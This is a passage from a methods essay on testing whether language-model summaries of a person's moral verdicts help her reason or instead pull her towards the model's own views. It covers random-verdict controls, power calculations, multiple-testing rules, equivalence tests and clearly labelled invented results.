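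Kirgis found evidence of such a shared leaning among 21 models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model rated 116 descriptions of people breaking a moral or social norm, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans in an earlier survey. On average, the models treated cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty as more serious than people did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less serious. Ratings also differed between companies, with OpenAI's models rating disloyalty especially low. Larger and more capable models tended to be further from the human average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so experimenters would need to repeat the test with the ones they plan to use.

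A shared leaning of this kind could affect Ana's eighth case, in which a man falsely tells the police that he was the driver so that his brother avoids a speeding fine. Another participant might excuse him because brothers should protect each other. Two models that both give little weight to loyalty might each write that a lie is acceptable when it spares someone a penalty. She would then read much the same principle whichever model she was assigned, and neither version would mention her reason.

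Experimenters should use the models' own ratings to choose models that differ on the values their cases involve. If no two available models differ enough, experimenters can instruct one to give more weight to loyalty. They still need a group that doesn't use AI.

### Principles from meaningless verdicts

The most direct way to find a model's default principles is to give it random verdicts. Experimenters can toss a coin for each of the ten lies, record "wrong" or "not wrong", and repeat this to make 200 lists. They then ask the extracting model for a principle from each list, using the same instructions as in the real study.

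On average, any fixed rule matches five of the ten verdicts in a random list, so a model that looked only for the best fit would write the harm rule and the agreement rule about equally often. Suppose the model being tested writes the harm rule for 90 of the 200 lists, the agreement rule for 10 and other rules for 60, and reports no clear pattern for the remaining 40. The harm rule matches at least eight verdicts in only about 5.5 percent of random lists, or about 11 of the 200. So for at least 79 or so of the 90 lists, the model wrote the harm rule even though the rule fits them less well than it fits Ana's verdicts.

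Coin tosses are better for this purpose than shuffled copies of Ana's verdicts, though the shuffled copies are useful for making control principles. Every shuffled copy has six lies marked "wrong", so the rule "every lie is wrong" always matches six verdicts, while the harm rule and the agreement rule match 5.2 on average. A model that writes "every lie is wrong" for shuffled lists may just be choosing the rule that fits best.

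The instructions should let the model answer that there is no pattern. If it writes a fluent principle for nearly every random list, the one it shows Ana is no evidence that it found a pattern in her verdicts.

The model's preference for harm rules could also come from the cases, since Ana's list includes an armed attacker, a fire alarm and a car with failing brakes. Experimenters can ask people to write principles from the same random lists, and can test the model on a second set of lies in which nobody is in danger. If people also write harm rules for almost half the lists, the model's preference may be an ordinary response to the cases. Participants could still adopt that preference from the model, even though it would not be unique to the model.

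Real verdicts have more structure than random ones, so a model may rely on its defaults less often when it reads them. Experimenters can measure the difference by replacing two, four or six of a real participant's ten verdicts with coin tosses. If the model writes many different principles for the intact lists but mostly harm rules once two verdicts are random, a few careless answers from a participant could be enough to make the model show her its own default principle.

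## A complete experiment worked through with numbers

The controls and measures fit into one experiment with five groups and three sessions over three weeks. The experimenters preregister it by publishing the groups, outcomes and tests before collecting data. They test whether the feedback loop helps people find principles that fit their own judgments, and whether it moves them towards the extracting model's views.

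### Groups, schedule and cases

On day 1, each participant judges 60 short cases about lying, saying whether each lie is wrong and rating it from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong). Two extracting models with different moral leanings, A and B, each read her verdicts on 20 of the cases and write a principle. They do this for every participant, including those who will never read a principle. Both models also rate all 60 cases themselves. On day 8, each participant judges the 60 cases again, and a computer assigns her at random to one of five groups.

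| Group | What its members do next on day 8 |
|---|---|
| Asked again | Go straight to the next test |
| Unaided reflection | Answer a fixed list of neutral questions about the cases, for as long as the loop takes |
| Mismatched principle | Go through the loop with a principle that A or B induced from another participant's judgments |
| Own principle, model A | Go through the loop with the principle that A induced from their own judgments |
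| Own principle, model B | Go through the loop with the principle that B induced from their own judgments |

Everyone who reads a principle sees the same true description, that a language model wrote it from one participant's answers. All five groups then judge half the cases again. On day 22, they judge all 60 without a reminder, and then each person writes down the rule about lying she now accepts.

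Of the 60 cases, 20 are read by the models and discussed in the loop, and 20 are held out. The other 20 form ten matched pairs, and the two cases in each pair differ in details that people in a pilot study said should not matter. At 20 seconds a case, a full round takes 20 minutes.

The experimenters score five outcomes:

- Coherence is the share of the ten matched pairs that a person judges alike on day 22.
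- Held-out accuracy is the share of her held-out verdicts from day 8, before the loop, that match the rule she writes on day 22. Raters who don't know her group apply the rule.
- Model pull is the share of the distance to the model's ratings that she travels, minus the figure for the asked-again group.
- Faithfulness is the share of her verdicts on the 20 discussed cases, as she gave them on day 8 before the loop, that she still gives on day 22.
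- Two-week stability is the share of the verdicts she changed during day 8 that stay changed on day 22.

Coherence, held-out accuracy and model pull are the primary outcomes, which determine what the experimenters may claim. Model pull is included because models can shift people's opinions even without instructions to persuade, as they did in the spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026).

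Two baselines also make pull easier to measure. The experimenters use the day 1 ratings to calculate the distance to the model, and the change between days 8 and 22 to calculate the revision. An error in a day 1 rating then affects only the distance, and an error in a day 8 rating affects only the revision, so people who merely waver should show a pull of about zero.

### How many people

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the size of a study that compares two groups:

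people per group = 16 / d²

A study with 16/d² people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardised difference of d between the groups at the usual 5 percent significance threshold (80 percent power). A difference of 0.4 needs 100 people per group, and a difference of 0.2 needs 400. For 90 percent power, the 16 in the formula becomes 21.

The experiment needs enough participants to detect the difference between people shown their own principles and people shown mismatched ones, because this is likely to be the smallest difference that matters. The two groups differ only in how well the principles fit the reader, and some mismatched principles will fit anyway because participants share views. If a fitting principle has an effect of 0.5 standard deviations and 58 percent of random partners share the reader's view, the measured difference is only 0.21 standard deviations.

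An experiment with 2,159 people shows how much harder it is to compare two treatments than to compare one with a control. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), people judged moral dilemmas twice. Between the two judgments, the treatment groups saw a summary of how controversial a dilemma was, a summary of how sure groups of people were about it, or both. Judgments weakened in 5.3 percent of cases in the control group, 15.9 percent after the controversy summary, 10.6 percent after the certainty summary and 12.1 percent after both. By Lehr's rule for percentages, detecting the difference between the control group and the controversy summary takes about 135 judgments per group, while detecting the difference between the certainty summary and the combined one takes about 7,200 per group.

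Published effects of AI on moral views are a poor guide to sample size when the models had one-sided instructions. The difference of 0.53 in rule scores that Lyu and colleagues found after two weeks would take only 57 people per group to detect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* planned for a difference of 0.5, which required 35 people for its paired tests. A model that only summarises verdicts should have a smaller effect, so the experimenters plan for 0.2.

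| Step in the calculation | People per group |
|---|---|
| Two equal groups, a difference of 0.2, 80 percent power | 400 |
| Combine both own-principle groups and compare them with the mismatched group | 300 |
| Adjust for the two baselines | 200 |
| Raise the power to 90 percent | 263 |
| Recruit extra people to allow for losses | about 420 |

Combining the groups helps because comparing 600 people with 300 is as precise as comparing 400 with 400. The baselines help because they predict much of the difference between people's final scores. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) shows that adjusting for a baseline multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the baseline and the final score. With several baselines, r² is the share of the variation that they predict together. If scores from any two sessions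 correlate at 0.5, two baselines predict a third of the variation, and a required sample of 300 falls to 200. With the correlation of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for single dilemmas, it would fall to about 143. Scores on ten matched pairs may be less reliable, so 0.5 is a cautious guess that a pilot study should check.

The allowance for losses also comes from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who recruited 461 people for two sessions and could use the answers of 288. Many of the others failed an attention check. In the combined experiment, this check should come on day 1, so that people who fail it leave before the computer assigns anyone to a group. The experimenters recruit about 2,100 people and expect about 1,300 to finish.

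With 263 people in each group, the comparison between models A and B can detect a difference of about 0.2 with 80 percent power. That may not be enough to tell two ordinary models apart. *DeliberationBench* (2026), in which 4,088 Americans discussed 12 topics with one of six language models, found no significant overall differences between the models in how they changed people's beliefs. This is another reason to choose A and B for their different leanings.

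### How many cases

More cases per person can partly replace more people. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, use this formula for the spread of people's average scores:

SD of people's averages = √(between² + within² / cases)

"Between" is how much people truly differ from one another, and "within" is the noise in one person's answer to one case. Suppose the experimenters want to detect an average shift of 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. This example uses 1.6 points for the noise in the change of one rating, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, and a guess of 0.5 points for how much people's true shifts differ.

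| Cases per person | SD of people's average shifts | People per group, before adjusting for baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 305 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 202 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 151 |
| 60 | 0.54 | 117 |

Going from 5 cases to 20 halves the number of people needed, but going from 20 to 60 reduces it by less than a quarter. Baker and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from a gambling task, where increasing the number of choices from 5 to 40 cut the required sample from 400 people to 200, and further choices hardly helped. About 20 cases for each purpose is therefore a reasonable compromise, especially since a longer list would tire people.

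If everyone judges the same 60 cases, the result might depend on those particular lies. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same small set of materials, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum, which may be low. The experimenters can instead write 180 cases, divide them into three sets of 60 and give each person one set. Mismatched principles then come from someone who judged the same set.

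### Which results count

If the loop did nothing and the experimenters tested five independent outcomes at the 5 percent threshold, they would have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one "effect". In its guidance on trials with several outcomes, the US drug regulator (FDA) advises that no stricter threshold is necessary when a drug has to succeed on every primary outcome, because there is only one way to succeed. But this requirement reduces power. With two independent outcomes at 80 percent power each, a trial of a drug that works would succeed on both only 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). This is why the sample-size calculation used 90 percent power.

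The experimenters apply this rule to the claim that the loop helps, so people who read their own principle must do better than the mismatched group on both coherence and held-out accuracy. The test for influence keeps its own 5 percent threshold, since a false alarm about influence cannot make the loop look helpful. It also must not depend on the other tests. Under the fixed-sequence method that the FDA describes, researchers test outcomes in a set order and stop at the first failure, so if the test for help came first and failed, the experimenters could not report that the model had moved people.

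The researchers can use the Holm procedure for the secondary results. With four tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Questions about who benefits most should stay exploratory. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the difference between two subgroups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If that difference is also half as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people. The experimenters might need about 21,000 participants instead of 1,300 to learn whether the loop helps younger people more than older ones.

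### Supporting a claim of no influence

A non-significant test for model pull doesn't show that the model had no influence, because the experiment may have had too few people to detect it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports a search of one psychology journal for the words "no effect". Almost all of the 108 articles found based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

Lakens recommends setting bounds in advance around the effects that are too small to matter, and running two tests, one to reject effects below the lower bound and one to reject effects above the upper bound. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the bounds. Narrower bounds require more participants. For 80 percent power, bounds of ±0.2 standard deviations require 429 people per group, and bounds of ±0.1 require 1,713.

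Suppose the experimenters set the bounds for model pull at ±0.05. A pull within those bounds would move someone who starts four points away from the model at most 0.2 points towards it.

| Model pull (invented) | 90 percent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | too small to matter |
| 0.025 | 0.01 to 0.04 | above zero, but too small to matter |
| 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | undecided |
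| 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | influence |

Researchers misreport the undecided result as no influence more often than any other result. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend an extension called three-sided testing, which also lets researchers conclude that an effect lies above or below the bounds, without reducing statistical power.

Whether 0.05 is a small enough bound depends on how often people will use the loop. If each session moved a person 5 percent of the remaining distance and nothing faded, 20 sessions would move her 64 percent of the way (1 − 0.95²⁰). This is an upper estimate because many effects fade, but a company that plans weekly sessions should set a narrower bound.

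The experimenters can claim that the loop helps without moving people towards the model only if the tests of coherence, held-out accuracy and equivalence all succeed. If each test has 90 percent power and the tests are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 73 percent.

### Five invented results

The results below are invented. They come from a simple calculation in which everyone has a settled view of each case, the same for both cases in a matched pair, and departs from it by mistake in 10 percent of verdicts. In the asked-again and unaided groups, these views and the error rate stay the same, so on average 82 percent of pairs match, people keep 82 percent of their starting verdicts, and the rules they write match 70 percent of their held-out verdicts. Half of the verdicts they change on day 8 stay changed.

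In four of the patterns, the slip rate of people who read their own principle falls to 5 percent. The effects are deliberately larger than experimenters should expect, to make the patterns easy to see. In each cell, the first figure is for people who read their own principle and the second is for the mismatched group.

| Pattern (invented) | Coherence | Faithfulness | Held-out accuracy | Model pull | Two-week stability |
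|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real help | 91% / 82% | 86% / 82% | 80% / 70% | 0 / 0 | 66% / 50% |
| Generic benefit of any principle | 91% / 91% | 86% / 86% | 70% / 70% | 0 / 0 | 66% / 66% |
| Imported views | 91% / 82% | 68% / 82% | 65% / 70% | 0.50 / 0 | 85% / 50% |
| Noise | 82% / 82% | 82% / 82% | 70% / 70% | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% |
| Help and influence together | 91% / 82% | 82% / 82% | 77% / 70% | 0.10 / 0 | 73% / 50% |

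In the real help pattern, people who read their own principle become more consistent and can state a rule that describes the verdicts they gave before the loop. Their faithfulness is slightly higher than that of people who were only asked again, because they slip less often and so repeat more of their earlier answers. Strangers' principles have no effect, so the benefit depends on the principle fitting the reader.

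If the benefit is generic, coherence rises by the same nine points over the unaided group, but it rises just as much for people who read a stranger's rule. Reading any moral rule seems to have made people more careful. That may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the model summarised anyone's commitments, and a printed list of maxims might work as well.

The imported views pattern has the same coherence scores as real help, so measuring only coherence would make it look like a success. In this pattern, people disagree with the model in half of all cases and adopt its verdict in half of those, so a quarter of their settled views change. Faithfulness falls to 68 percent, and the rules they write predict their old verdicts worse than the rules of people who reflected alone. If the experimenters had collected the held-out verdicts only after the loop, the rules in both this pattern and the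 real help pattern would have scored 84 percent.

Stability is highest when people adopt the model's views, because they have replaced one settled view with another instead of correcting slips. Comparing the two models confirms that the new views came from the model whose principles people read. If people start evenly split on the cases where A and B give opposite verdicts, then after the loop the share who side with A is 45 points higher among those who read A's principles than among those who read B's. In the real help pattern, the difference is zero.

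If the changes in answers are noise, all five groups score the same, even though many of the conflicts on people's screens have disappeared. Two-week stability is 50 percent because a verdict on day 22 must match either the old answer or the changed one, and the two are equally likely if both vary randomly around the same view. Real scores would scatter around these averages, and an equivalence test would show whether the differences between groups are small enough to ignore.

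The mixed pattern is probably the most realistic. People slip less often and write a better rule, but they also adopt the model's verdict in a tenth of the cases where they disagreed with it. Faithfulness is 82 percent, the same as for people who only wavered, because the steadier answers raise it and the adopted verdicts lower it by the same amount. An experimenter who relied on faithfulness to detect influence would find none. But model pull is 0.10, twice the bound, and A's readers and B's readers differ by 9 points.

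The experimenters should report this result as both help and influence, without subtracting one from the other. They can also check whether the help depends on the influence by scoring coherence only on the pairs where a person already agreed with the model before the loop, since the model had no different verdict to move them toward. If coherence rises as much on those pairs as on the others, people would probably have gained as much from a model that moved them less.

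### Questions the experiment cannot settle

Even the real help pattern would not show that people's moral views had improved. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, so someone who contradicts herself has made a mistake. But removing the contradiction may not remove the mistake. Suppose Ana condemns one case in a matched pair and excuses the other, and the correct verdict is the same for both, so she has made one error. If she makes the verdicts match by changing one at random, she ends up with either no errors or two, which still averages one. She reduces her errors on average only if the verdicts she keeps are right more often than the ones she drops. Nobody can test that without knowing the correct answers to moral questions.

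De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a language model to argue about morality, and its verdicts became steadier. But it also accepted the user's framing of a problem more often than before (7.5 percent of the time, up from 5.2), and it sided with the narrator about as often as before, even when the other person in the dispute told the story. Verdicts can therefore be steadier in one respect and easier to sway in another. This may not happen in people, but the five outcomes would not reveal it if it did.

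The experiment also can't settle whether persuading people with a good new reason should count against the model. In the mixed pattern, the pull of 0.10 might come entirely from people who were convinced by a consideration they had never thought of. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that philosophers need not worry when judgments change for reasons, and would probably welcome such changes. But the pull score is the same whether the reasons were good or bad.

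One response is to compare the model's influence with a kind that people already accept. *DeliberationBench* compares opinion shifts after conversations with language models to those in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue with one another. The experimenters could add a sixth group that discusses the cases in threes, which would require another 263 people who finish the experiment. If the model moved people in the same direction as discussion did, its influence would look less worrying. But people in a discussion also defer to each other, and discussion can strengthen a prejudice the group shares, so agreement with the group doesn't make a reason good.

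The experimenters could instead rate the reasons themselves, but then the score would partly measure how close participants had come to the experimenters' own moral views. They can at least report model pull twice, once for all changes and once leaving out those that people could explain in their own words on day 22. Readers who count any movement towards the model as influence can use the higher figure, and those who accept movement for reasons can use the lower, though people also give reasons for views they never held.
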